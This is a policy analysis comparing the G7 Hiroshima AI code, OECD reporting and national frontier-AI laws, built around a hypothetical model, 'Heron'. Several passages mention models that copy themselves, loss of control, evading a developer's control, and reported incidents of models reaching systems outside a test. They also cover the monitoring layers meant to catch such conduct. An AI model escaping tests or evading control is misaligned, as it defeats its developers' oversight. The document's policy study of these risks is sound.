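The G7 had a code of conduct for advanced AI before the EU finished its law, largely because a voluntary code needs no parliamentary vote. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly. By the end of October they had agreed on guiding principles for developers and a more detailed eleven-point code. The leaders said both documents would need review as the technology changed (G7, 2023). In December the group's digital ministers combined the code with principles for everyone who develops or uses AI. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024) describes the result as the first policy package of its kind that G7 leaders had agreed on.

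The G7 governments seem to have meant their *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* as a stopgap. They ask developers to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Each country may implement the code in its own way.

### What a developer should do under the code

The code covers "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems", but it sets no compute threshold or capability test for identifying them. Heron's provider would have to decide for itself whether the code covers the model.

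Six of the eleven points bear on growing capabilities. The first is about testing. A developer should test at several checkpoints, particularly before release, using both its own staff and independent outsiders. The risks to consider include:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software weaknesses
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
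- models that copy themselves or train other models

Self-copying is the closest the code comes to addressing loss of control, a phrase it does not use. The G7 accepted that a developer might have good reasons to include hacking ability in a model, because defenders can use it too. Heron's skill at breaking into computers therefore does not by itself breach the code.

After release, the developer should watch for misuse and weaknesses, for example by paying outsiders who find them. It should publish a report on every significant new release, including the results of adversarial testing. It should also share information about dangerous capabilities, incidents and attempts to get around safeguards with other developers and, "as appropriate", with public authorities. The code sets no deadline for sharing this information and doesn't name an authority to receive it.

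One of the two remaining points of the six says that a developer should adopt a risk management policy, disclose it and keep it up to date. The other, on security, says that it should store model weights in a secure environment with limited access and run a programme to detect insider threats. The code's other five points cover marking AI-generated content, safety research, AI for global challenges, technical standards, and data protection and copyright.

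Under the code, Heron's provider should reduce the danger from pathogens until the model does not pose "unreasonable risks", but the code doesn't define that term. The preamble describes as unacceptable any development or deployment of AI that poses "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This reads like a prohibition, but the code sets no threshold and gives no one the job of applying it, so the company can decide that its safeguards are good enough and release the model. The EU's Code of Practice at least requires signatories to set their limits in advance.

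### How the reporting works

The G7 promised in 2023 to find ways of monitoring the code, and it later gave the job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that researches policy and sets common standards. The OECD tested a questionnaire in the summer of 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD launched the finished version in February 2025.

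The first version of the questionnaire had 39 open questions in seven sections. The sections covered finding risks, managing risks and security, transparency, internal governance and incidents, marking AI content, research, and wider benefits to society. Version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May, keeps the seven sections but combines tick-boxes with written answers. It also distinguishes companies that develop models from those that build applications or use them, and adds questions about agents.

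Organisations that do not develop frontier models can also take part. RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and a preparatory school in South Korea have both submitted reports. Participants must come from a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This seems to exclude companies based in China, and the list of reports contains none from them.

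A participant must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again within 12 months. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Its staff check that the participant is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In return, the participant appears under the "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD says this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

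A company that never reports is left off the list but faces no other consequence. One that stops reporting may lose its place under the brand. The OECD can also remove a company for giving false information or acting against its own report. But OECD staff do not check the answers, so a journalist, researcher or employee would probably have to discover the discrepancy first.

### Who has reported

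Nineteen organisations reported in the first round in April 2025, and the total reached 25 by the end of that year. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports under version 2.0, and four more had followed by the end of November.

The increase from 19 to 31 organisations is weak evidence about participation by frontier companies. Nine of the 31 are French, while no French organisation reported in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the new version was launched in Paris, so recruitment by the host country is a likely explanation. The number of Japanese companies stayed at seven.

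The OECD's list shows a mixed record among well-known model developers:

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Pledged in May 2026 to use version 2.0 | Reported under version 2.0 by end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
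| xAI | No | No | No |

Each round also includes an American entry with no name, which is probably Google's.

Meta and xAI are the most important companies missing from the G7's reporting system. Meta also refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but it still has the same legal duties under EU law. No law requires companies to follow the Hiroshima code, so the G7 cannot make either company answer the same questions as its competitors.

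The pledges offer a small test of how well organisations keep voluntary promises. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it named 55 organisations that had committed to report under it. Comparing those names with the list of reports shows that about 20 had reported six months later. The pledge had no deadline, although the OECD encouraged reports by 1 September and will include those that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. Many of the organisations that had not reported are also small companies that pose little danger. Still, filling in a questionnaire is much easier than holding back a profitable model, so a poor reporting record is a bad sign for harder commitments, and even a good one would be weak evidence that organisations would keep them.

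Amazon's case also tests the rule on yearly reports. Its only report, dated 31 October 2025, was more than twelve months old by the end of November 2026 but was still on the OECD's public list.

### What the reports contain

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed outside study of the first round. Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or observed the framework. They also sought out people who knew little about the framework and companies that knew of it but had not reported, whereas earlier studies by the OECD and the University of Tokyo had drawn mostly on organisations that took part.

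They found that companies valued the exercise internally. Preparing a report could push a company with weak procedures to improve them, and could make departments of a larger company coordinate. But outsiders would struggle to compare the reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Several companies marked multiple questions as "not applicable", and some wrote as developers of AI while others wrote as users of it.

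The most serious limitation for tracking capabilities is that only one of the 24 reports focused on specific models. Thirteen described company-wide practices, and 10 mixed these with details of particular models. A reader could learn that Heron's provider tests for biological risks, who approves its releases and how it handles complaints, without learning that the tests on Heron were inconclusive.

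Yearly reporting makes this worse because, at the pace METR measured up to 2025, the time horizon of AI agents more than triples between one report and the next. The code recommends a separate public report for each significant release, and the questionnaire covers whether a company publishes such reports. But the OECD does not check whether the reports exist or whether the tests in them were sound.

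Version 2.0 deals with part of the problem because readers can count the ticked boxes, as the OECD's staff have begun to do. *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data the agent can reach, rather than just the model.

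That difference would matter for Heron, because the same model is much more dangerous with access to a company's servers than in a chat window. The count of eight may be too low, since an organisation could assess its systems properly without describing this in its report. Nobody checked that the practices exist or work, so the count of twenty may be too high. The counts are mainly useful for showing which precautions companies consider worth mentioning, and for giving researchers questions to ask the other eighteen.

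According to Bogen and colleagues, University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations and met objections to a proposal to score or rank the reports. It is reasonable to object, since a scorer might reward long answers over good practice. But a voluntary system depends on reputation, and companies gain little reputation for being careful if their reports aren't compared.

For companies that already comply with EU law, reporting is relatively easy. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and its Code of Practice. Its analysis, *Bridging frameworks*, published by the OECD, reports that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly with the EU requirements. The G7 system adds publicity. A provider sends its Model Report to the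 AI Office, whereas anyone can read its answers to the OECD, which could help customers and researchers in countries with no AI law of their own.

### What the G7 agreed in 2026

The G7 discussed the risks of advanced AI three times in 2026, in increasingly specific language. The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May. The United States took part, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In their declaration (G7, 2026), the ministers recognised that AI may have design flaws and security weaknesses, and that people may misuse it for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but they did not mention loss of control.

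The ministers wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks. They praised the revised reporting framework and promised talks on making companies' and countries' risk assessment methods easier to compare, but they placed no new requirements on developers. Much of the declaration is about other matters, such as helping small businesses adopt AI, data centres' energy use and protecting children online.

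At their meeting in Evian from 15 to 17 June, G7 leaders said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, such as Anthropic's. This access could help a government find weaknesses in its own networks before attackers do, but it would also make that government dependent on the United States, which could presumably decide who counts as trusted.

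The ministers met again online on 20 October to discuss the security of frontier models. The French chair's statement went further than the May declaration, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report based on the government's provisional translation. The statement listed unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control as a risk, alongside cybersecurity problems and deliberate misuse. The ministers discussed precautions that providers could take at every stage of development, including before release. The statement also called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

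One option in the statement was a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's response if frontier models developed suddenly in a way that affected several fields at once. Four G7 groups now share the subject, covering digital policy, cybersecurity, cyber risks to finance, and cyber questions in foreign policy. If Heron proved able to break into banks' systems, all four would have some responsibility, with none clearly in charge. A single group could save days in an emergency, although it would have no more legal power over Heron's provider than the four have now.

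The governments have not decided to create it. A chair's statement is also weaker evidence of agreement than a joint declaration, because it gives the presidency's account of the discussion. The statement does show that G7 ministers were discussing loss of control within five months of a declaration that omitted it. The United States took part, which matters because it will hold the presidency in 2027 and can choose not to pursue the idea.

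In the autumn, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his foreign counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November, refers to a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe and secure.

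### The case for a voluntary code, and the case against

The code's obvious advantage is speed. The G7 agreed it about five months after launching the process, which gave developers guidance almost two years before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Monitoring was much slower. The first company reports appeared in April 2025, less than four months before those EU duties took effect. For the code's first year and a half, the public therefore had no common set of answers from companies to help it judge whether anyone was following the code.

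A voluntary code is also quicker to revise. The OECD added questions about agents little more than a year after the first reports, without legislation. This is valuable when capabilities change from month to month, as long as the companies building the most capable models answer the new questions.

The second advantage is the number of countries involved. By August 2026, 69 countries and the EU had joined the Friends Group, which supports the aims of the Hiroshima process, according to 春夏冬. Many of these countries are unlikely to be able to regulate an American developer by themselves, but their governments and companies can ask for answers to a shared set of questions when they buy AI. Countries that want to legislate can also use the questions as a common starting point, which could spare developers from preparing different documents for each country.

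American participation is probably the best argument for the voluntary code, because a stricter text without the United States would have covered fewer of the important models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and a binding G7 rule on them would need US consent and then a US law. The voluntary process has already continued through a change of administration in Washington. The United States helped agree the code in 2023, and its representatives joined in praising the reporting framework in 2026.

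The case against the code is that governments could agree on it easily because it required so little of them and the companies. It does not oblige anyone to test a model, publish a bad result or delay a release. The companies that report may be the ones that were already fairly careful, in which case the reporting system causes little of the good behaviour it describes. Twenty reports from organisations that chose to take part also cannot establish the "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency" that the OECD saw signs of in its analysis of the first round, because there is no comparison with what the same organisations would have disclosed anyway.

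Competition makes the weakness worse as capabilities grow. If Heron's provider waits three months to resolve its doubts about pathogens, it gives up three months of sales and can lose customers to a rival outside the system. A careful company loses more when its model is more valuable, so a code that works tolerably well for modest precautions may fail for the models where caution matters most.

Public reports have some force. A company that publishes its safety procedures and attests that the description is accurate takes a risk if it abandons them, because employees can compare the report with what they see at work, and customers may have legal claims if the company misled them. This works only for specific statements, since a promise of "appropriate" testing is almost impossible to break.

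The G7 could tighten the system without passing a law. Companies could report separately on each of their most capable models and say in advance what results would make them withhold one. Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification of the reported information, and the OECD already reserves the right to request supporting evidence, which it would not publish. It could request this evidence from a few frontier developers each year.

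A company can respond to any of these demands by leaving the system. Meta and xAI have stayed out even though it only requires companies to answer a questionnaire, and nobody checks the answers. Stricter requirements would be unlikely to attract them and might drive away some current participants. A modest increase in scrutiny would still be worth trying, since OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have each reported twice and would attract attention if they withdrew. Closer scrutiny could give the public better information about their models, though it could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous one.

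## What G7 members require at home

The Hiroshima code lets each government decide how to implement it, and the seven have chosen very different approaches. None requires a developer to get permission before releasing a more capable model. They differ on whether the developer must notify the state and whether the state could then order the model off the market because of its capabilities.

| G7 member | Main text for developers of frontier models | May a developer release a more capable model without permission? | Must it tell the state? | Can the state stop the model? |
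|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal statute; California's SB 53 (2025); New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Not the federal government; California, if SB 53 covers the developer | No |
| United Kingdom | No general AI statute | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) | Yes | No, but it should cooperate with government inquiries | No |
| Canada | Voluntary code (2023) | Yes | No | No |
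| France, Germany and Italy | AI Act (2024, amended in 2026) | Yes, if it carries out its duties | Yes, the European Commission | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw it |

A government with a "no" in the last column may still be able to act against an AI product that breaks some other law. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating in the country for about a month because of how OpenAI handled personal data. But such an order has little to do with capability. The authority could stop a weak chatbot that mishandles personal data, yet have no data protection grounds to stop Heron if Heron's provider handles such data properly.

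### California and New York

California's SB 53, the first American law on the safety of frontier models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above a very high level of compute, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A new company with rich investors and no sales could train Heron and avoid most of these duties, although it would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model.

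ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, and an analysis by the California Legislature set out the main duties. A large developer must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and update it every year
- publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model
- send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk from models that only its own staff use
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services
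- protect employees who report safety problems

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. These include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Heron's hacking and its possible help with pathogens could both meet this definition.

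Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to 3%. Penalties for several violations would add up, and a lawsuit would be embarrassing, but the fines would not deter a company that expected to earn hundreds of millions from an early release.

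The most useful rule in SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. Under the Hiroshima code, a company that abandons a published promise risks little more than its reputation. But if Heron's provider promises in its framework not to release a model that can guide novices to a pathogen, and then releases one, it breaks California law. The company can still weaken the promise first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The rule also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to break.

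New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original article with one aligned with California's law, which has no such ban.

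MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final act also leaves out two protections from earlier drafts, third-party audits and whistleblower rules. The act exempts academic research. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes it as covering frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a Californian company with customers in New York will have to comply. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, the same as in California.

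New York goes further than California in one respect, by setting up a regulator. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, write rules under it and enforce parts of it, alongside the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Fees on large developers will fund the office. An office with its own staff and the power to make rules can respond to a new capability without waiting for the legislature. But it cannot turn a disclosure law into a licensing regime, and the department, which regulates banks, will have to compete with AI companies for people who understand frontier models.

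### Washington's attempt to override the states

President Donald Trump's administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 he signed an order stating that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he objected that state-by-state regulation creates a patchwork of 50 different regimes, which is hardest on start-ups.

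The order works indirectly because a president cannot cancel a state law. Congress can override one (preemption), and a court can strike one down. The order set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules, and told the president's advisers to draft a preemption bill.

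The order cites Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems as an example of a bad law. The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against that law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The order does not mention SB 53, but it directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that violate the constitutional right to free speech by forcing developers to disclose information. SB 53 consists mostly of disclosure duties, so it is an obvious candidate for a challenge on those grounds. The planned preemption bill was to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. The order did not list catastrophic risk among these exemptions, but it left room to add topics.

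By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override those laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

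By September, Senate negotiators were working on a very different bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. This would change the American answer to the third question from no to yes. For someone worried mainly about catastrophic risk, it could be a good trade, since neither California nor New York can block a model, but it would be a bad one if the final bill kept the override and lost the power to block.

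The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state AI laws to survive but think a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Trump can veto any bill, and his administration's record on mandatory rules suggests he might veto a strict one.

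### Federal testing by agreement

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models before release, but only with the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models with it in 2024, under President Joe Biden, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that extended this arrangement to the security agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a secret benchmark of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive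 it. An earlier version allowed up to 90 days, but in May the White House dropped plans to sign it because of worries about innovation, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

The executive order Trump signed states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. That rules out approval of the kind the FDA gives medicines, although some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

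Heron would probably count as a covered model because of its hacking ability. The doubt about pathogens wouldn't matter, since the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The government could use its 30 days to find weaknesses in its own networks and warn power companies or hospitals. If it found something alarming, it could ask the provider to delay the release, but the order gives it no power to require a delay.

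In practice, asking may be enough. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a commentary whose full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, pointed out in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Any limit on sharing matters to the other six G7 members, because their own testing depends on American companies' cooperation.

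Conner's label is plausible, because a company that wants federal contracts may not feel free to refuse a request from the security agencies. But a licence has published criteria, and the applicant can usually appeal a refusal. A secret arrangement could restrain a company more than a voluntary code while giving the public less evidence that it works. Until the text is public, it makes more sense to class the American system as voluntary, with an unknown degree of pressure on companies to comply.

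Trump added a public agreement on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
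2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The first layer is worded as it is because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

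Meta and xAI have joined the accord, which gives it one clear advantage over the Hiroshima reporting system. It also asks for outside auditors, a provision New York dropped from its law. But it names no one outside the company to receive the auditors' findings, so the public could not tell whether a signatory had fixed the problems they found.

The accord's title could mislead, because on the same day Trump signed an order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In US federal documents, the phrase can now refer to software as simple as a spam filter, whereas the bills that would ban superintelligence use the word for something far more powerful.

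### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Existing regulators apply current law to AI in their own fields, such as data protection, medicines, finance and online safety. None of them is responsible for deciding whether a general-purpose model is too dangerous to release.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, part of its science and technology department, tests frontier models and researches how to make them safer. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Keir Starmer's renamed it in February 2025 to stress crime and national security. Developers voluntarily give the institute access to models before release. It has no statutory right to demand access and cannot forbid a release.

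If Heron's provider cooperated, the institute's staff could test the model, whereas the EU's AI Office might get only a written report on the day of release. The British state could therefore know more about Heron than the European Commission but have less power to act. If the tests went badly, ministers would have to persuade the company to wait, or ask Parliament for emergency powers. If the provider refused to cooperate, the institute could test Heron only after its release, like any other customer.

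In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and it repeated the plan in the King's Speech that July. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. Its main AI policy was the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, which is about data centres, adoption and growth. It had also proposed a scheme to relax some existing rules for companies testing AI products. Its refusal in 2026 to back a ban on superintelligence is consistent with these policies, but it could still legislate for testing. Making the institute's access compulsory would be a small step, since the institute already has the staff and methods.

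### Japan

The main purpose of Japan's AI law, the AI Promotion Act, is to promote the technology. Parliament passed the act in May 2025, and all of it was in force by September. It created a strategy headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and required the government to draw up a national plan for AI.

Under Japan's act, companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures. The government must write guidelines in line with international norms, which lets Japan bring the Hiroshima code into domestic policy without making it binding. It must also study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and can respond with guidance and advice. The act contains no fines and gives officials no power to take a model off the market.

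Guidance can be more effective in Japan than this suggests. Companies there deal with the same ministries for decades and often follow official advice that they could legally ignore. Seven Japanese companies have also joined the Hiroshima reporting system, more than from most other G7 countries. But the most capable models come mainly from American companies, which have weaker ties to Japanese officials. If the government advised Heron's provider to delay and the provider refused, Japan could do no more under the act than make the refusal public. Other laws, such as privacy and criminal law, would still apply to particular harms.

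### Canada

Canada proposed a power to stop dangerous AI systems but did not enact it. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill, Bill C-27. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems and let a minister order a company to stop using or offering one that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Critics objected that it left most of the detail, including the meaning of "high-impact", to later regulations. The bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended before it had passed.

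Canada has adopted softer measures instead. In September 2023 it introduced a voluntary code under which developers of advanced generative AI should assess risks, test their systems and publish information about them. In November 2024 it opened an AI safety institute, which does research and has no powers over companies. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in May 2025, said soon afterwards that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that he would concentrate on the economic benefits.

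His talks in autumn 2026 about an international safety organisation suggest that the government has become more worried since. Working through the G7 makes sense for a country with few frontier developers, because a Canadian law could keep Heron out of Canada but could not make its provider test it properly before selling it elsewhere. But international talks take years, and in the meantime Canada depends on the provider's judgement.

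### France, Germany and Italy

Under the AI Act, the answers to all three questions are the same for France, Germany and Italy. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order Heron's provider to restrict or withdraw the model. Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so the French government has no more power over Heron than the Italian government does, even if the provider is French.

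National governments can add laws on matters the Act leaves open. Italy did so first, with Law 132 of September 2025. The law makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm someone by spreading a deepfake of them without their consent. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI, lawyers and other professionals must tell clients when they use it, and judges must make the decisions in a case themselves. The law also names the two Italian agencies that supervise AI under the EU rules.

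Italy's Law 132 adds penalties for people who misuse AI and conditions on how professionals use it, none of which concern how capable a model is. The law states that it creates no obligations beyond the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models, so the developer of Heron has the same obligations as it already had under EU law.

### What each government is trying to achieve

The US federal government says its policy is to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI with as few burdens as possible. In this view, delay is itself dangerous because China might catch up. Federal testing therefore concentrates on cyberattacks, where early access also helps the government defend itself, and avoids anything companies could call a licence.

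In regulating AI, California and New York first consider the harm a model could do. The RAISE Act text in the New York State Senate's records refers to creating "more transparency" and to care in proportion to foreseeable risks. But both states want to keep companies that are based there, and both governors rejected a stricter text before accepting a law based on disclosure.

Japan's government has said it wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Japanese companies and consumers had been slow to adopt it, which officials saw as the more immediate problem. Britain and Canada also put growth first, but Britain has spent more on finding out what the models can do. Britain therefore has better information than Canada while it waits to legislate, though this only helps if ministers are prepared to act on it.

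The AI Act aims to encourage trustworthy AI and protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It also keeps one set of rules across a market of 27 countries, so the power to stop a model belongs to the EU rather than to national governments. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, its three G7 countries, France, Germany and Italy, jointly proposed that developers of the most general models should follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a model developer to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively.

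France, Germany and Italy negotiated the strictest requirements in the table with the European Parliament and 24 other states, though all three had asked for something closer to the Hiroshima code. A G7 agreement on binding rules would need their consent and that of the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. None of those four has chosen such rules at national level.

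## Licensing and pauses: no development without permission

Under a licensing system, Heron's developer must wait for the authority's approval. Officials who are short of staff or unsure what the tests mean therefore delay Heron without having to prove anything, whereas under the AI Act or SB 53 it can go on sale if they do nothing. Licensing systems differ mainly in when developers need permission and what they must show to get it.

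### When a developer might need permission

The earliest stage at which a government could require a permit is when a company acquires computing power, either by building a large data centre or by buying or renting many advanced chips. This would be fairly easy to police because few companies make the chips, and the United States already requires export licences for its most advanced ones. But the authority would be judging a building or a shipment, possibly before the buyer had decided which models to train.

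A licence to train can prevent a dangerous model from existing, but the authority would have to decide from a plan instead of test results. It could reduce this problem by asking developers which results would make them stop training, and by licensing a training run in stages, with tests between them.

Requiring permission for internal use would close a gap in EU law, which may not apply to a Heron used only by staff in California. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses a weaker version, requiring companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop a successor. He is cautious about new AI regulation but finds this more practical than a pause on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves how AI is made. He asks whether such a pause would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that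 runs experiments and picks the best results. A pause that covered both would stop a lot of ordinary programming.

The authority has the most evidence at the time of release, but by then a thief may already have the weights. A release licence can still allow some kinds of access and not others. The authority might let vetted security firms use Heron on the company's servers but refuse permission to publish the weights.

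Some existing systems require explicit approval only at certain stages. An American drug company can start trials on people 30 days after it sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objects, but it needs explicit approval to sell the drug. An AI authority with few staff could likewise let most training runs go ahead after a short wait and save its full review for release.

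### What the applicant shows, and who decides

A company applying for a license can offer evidence about its model or about itself. It might show that skilled testers tried and failed to get dangerous help from the model, or that the model's safeguards withstood attack. It might also show that it has good security, competent staff and a record of reporting accidents. If governments license the company, as they do banks, it can update its models without applying again each time, but the authority learns less about each model.

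The judge could be a government agency or a private auditor. The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 relies on private auditors, which the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office calls "independent verification organizations". According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, CAISI would license these auditors and frontier developers would have to hire one regularly. The auditor would assess whether a company follows its own safety framework and takes adequate precautions against catastrophic risks. But the company could apparently ignore the auditor's recommendations, and its models would not need a licence.

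The authority also needs a way to withdraw a licence, which can be slow when the holder objects. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company ran another trial. The trial showed no benefit in 2019, but the approval lasted until 2023. Regulators can act faster in an emergency. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash in 2019, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom plant to shut down in 1987 after it learned that operators had slept on duty. An AI licensing law would need procedures for immediate suspension and for permanent withdrawal after a hearing, though neither would recall weights that the company had already published.

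### Why the AI Act is not a licensing law

Heron's provider notifies the European Commission about the model but does not apply for permission. If the Commission never replies, the provider can still finish training Heron and release it, as long as it carries out its duties.

The conformity assessment for high-risk systems looks more like a licence, but providers carry it out themselves for most of the stand-alone uses in Annex III. A few activities do need permission from someone else. Some products that contain AI, such as many medical devices, need a certificate from an independent body before sale. Police need approval for live facial recognition. Companies need approval for their plans to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions, although in some countries 30 days without an answer counts as approval. These permissions all depend on a system's purpose, so a much more capable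 model would not by itself trigger any of them.

### American proposals since 2023

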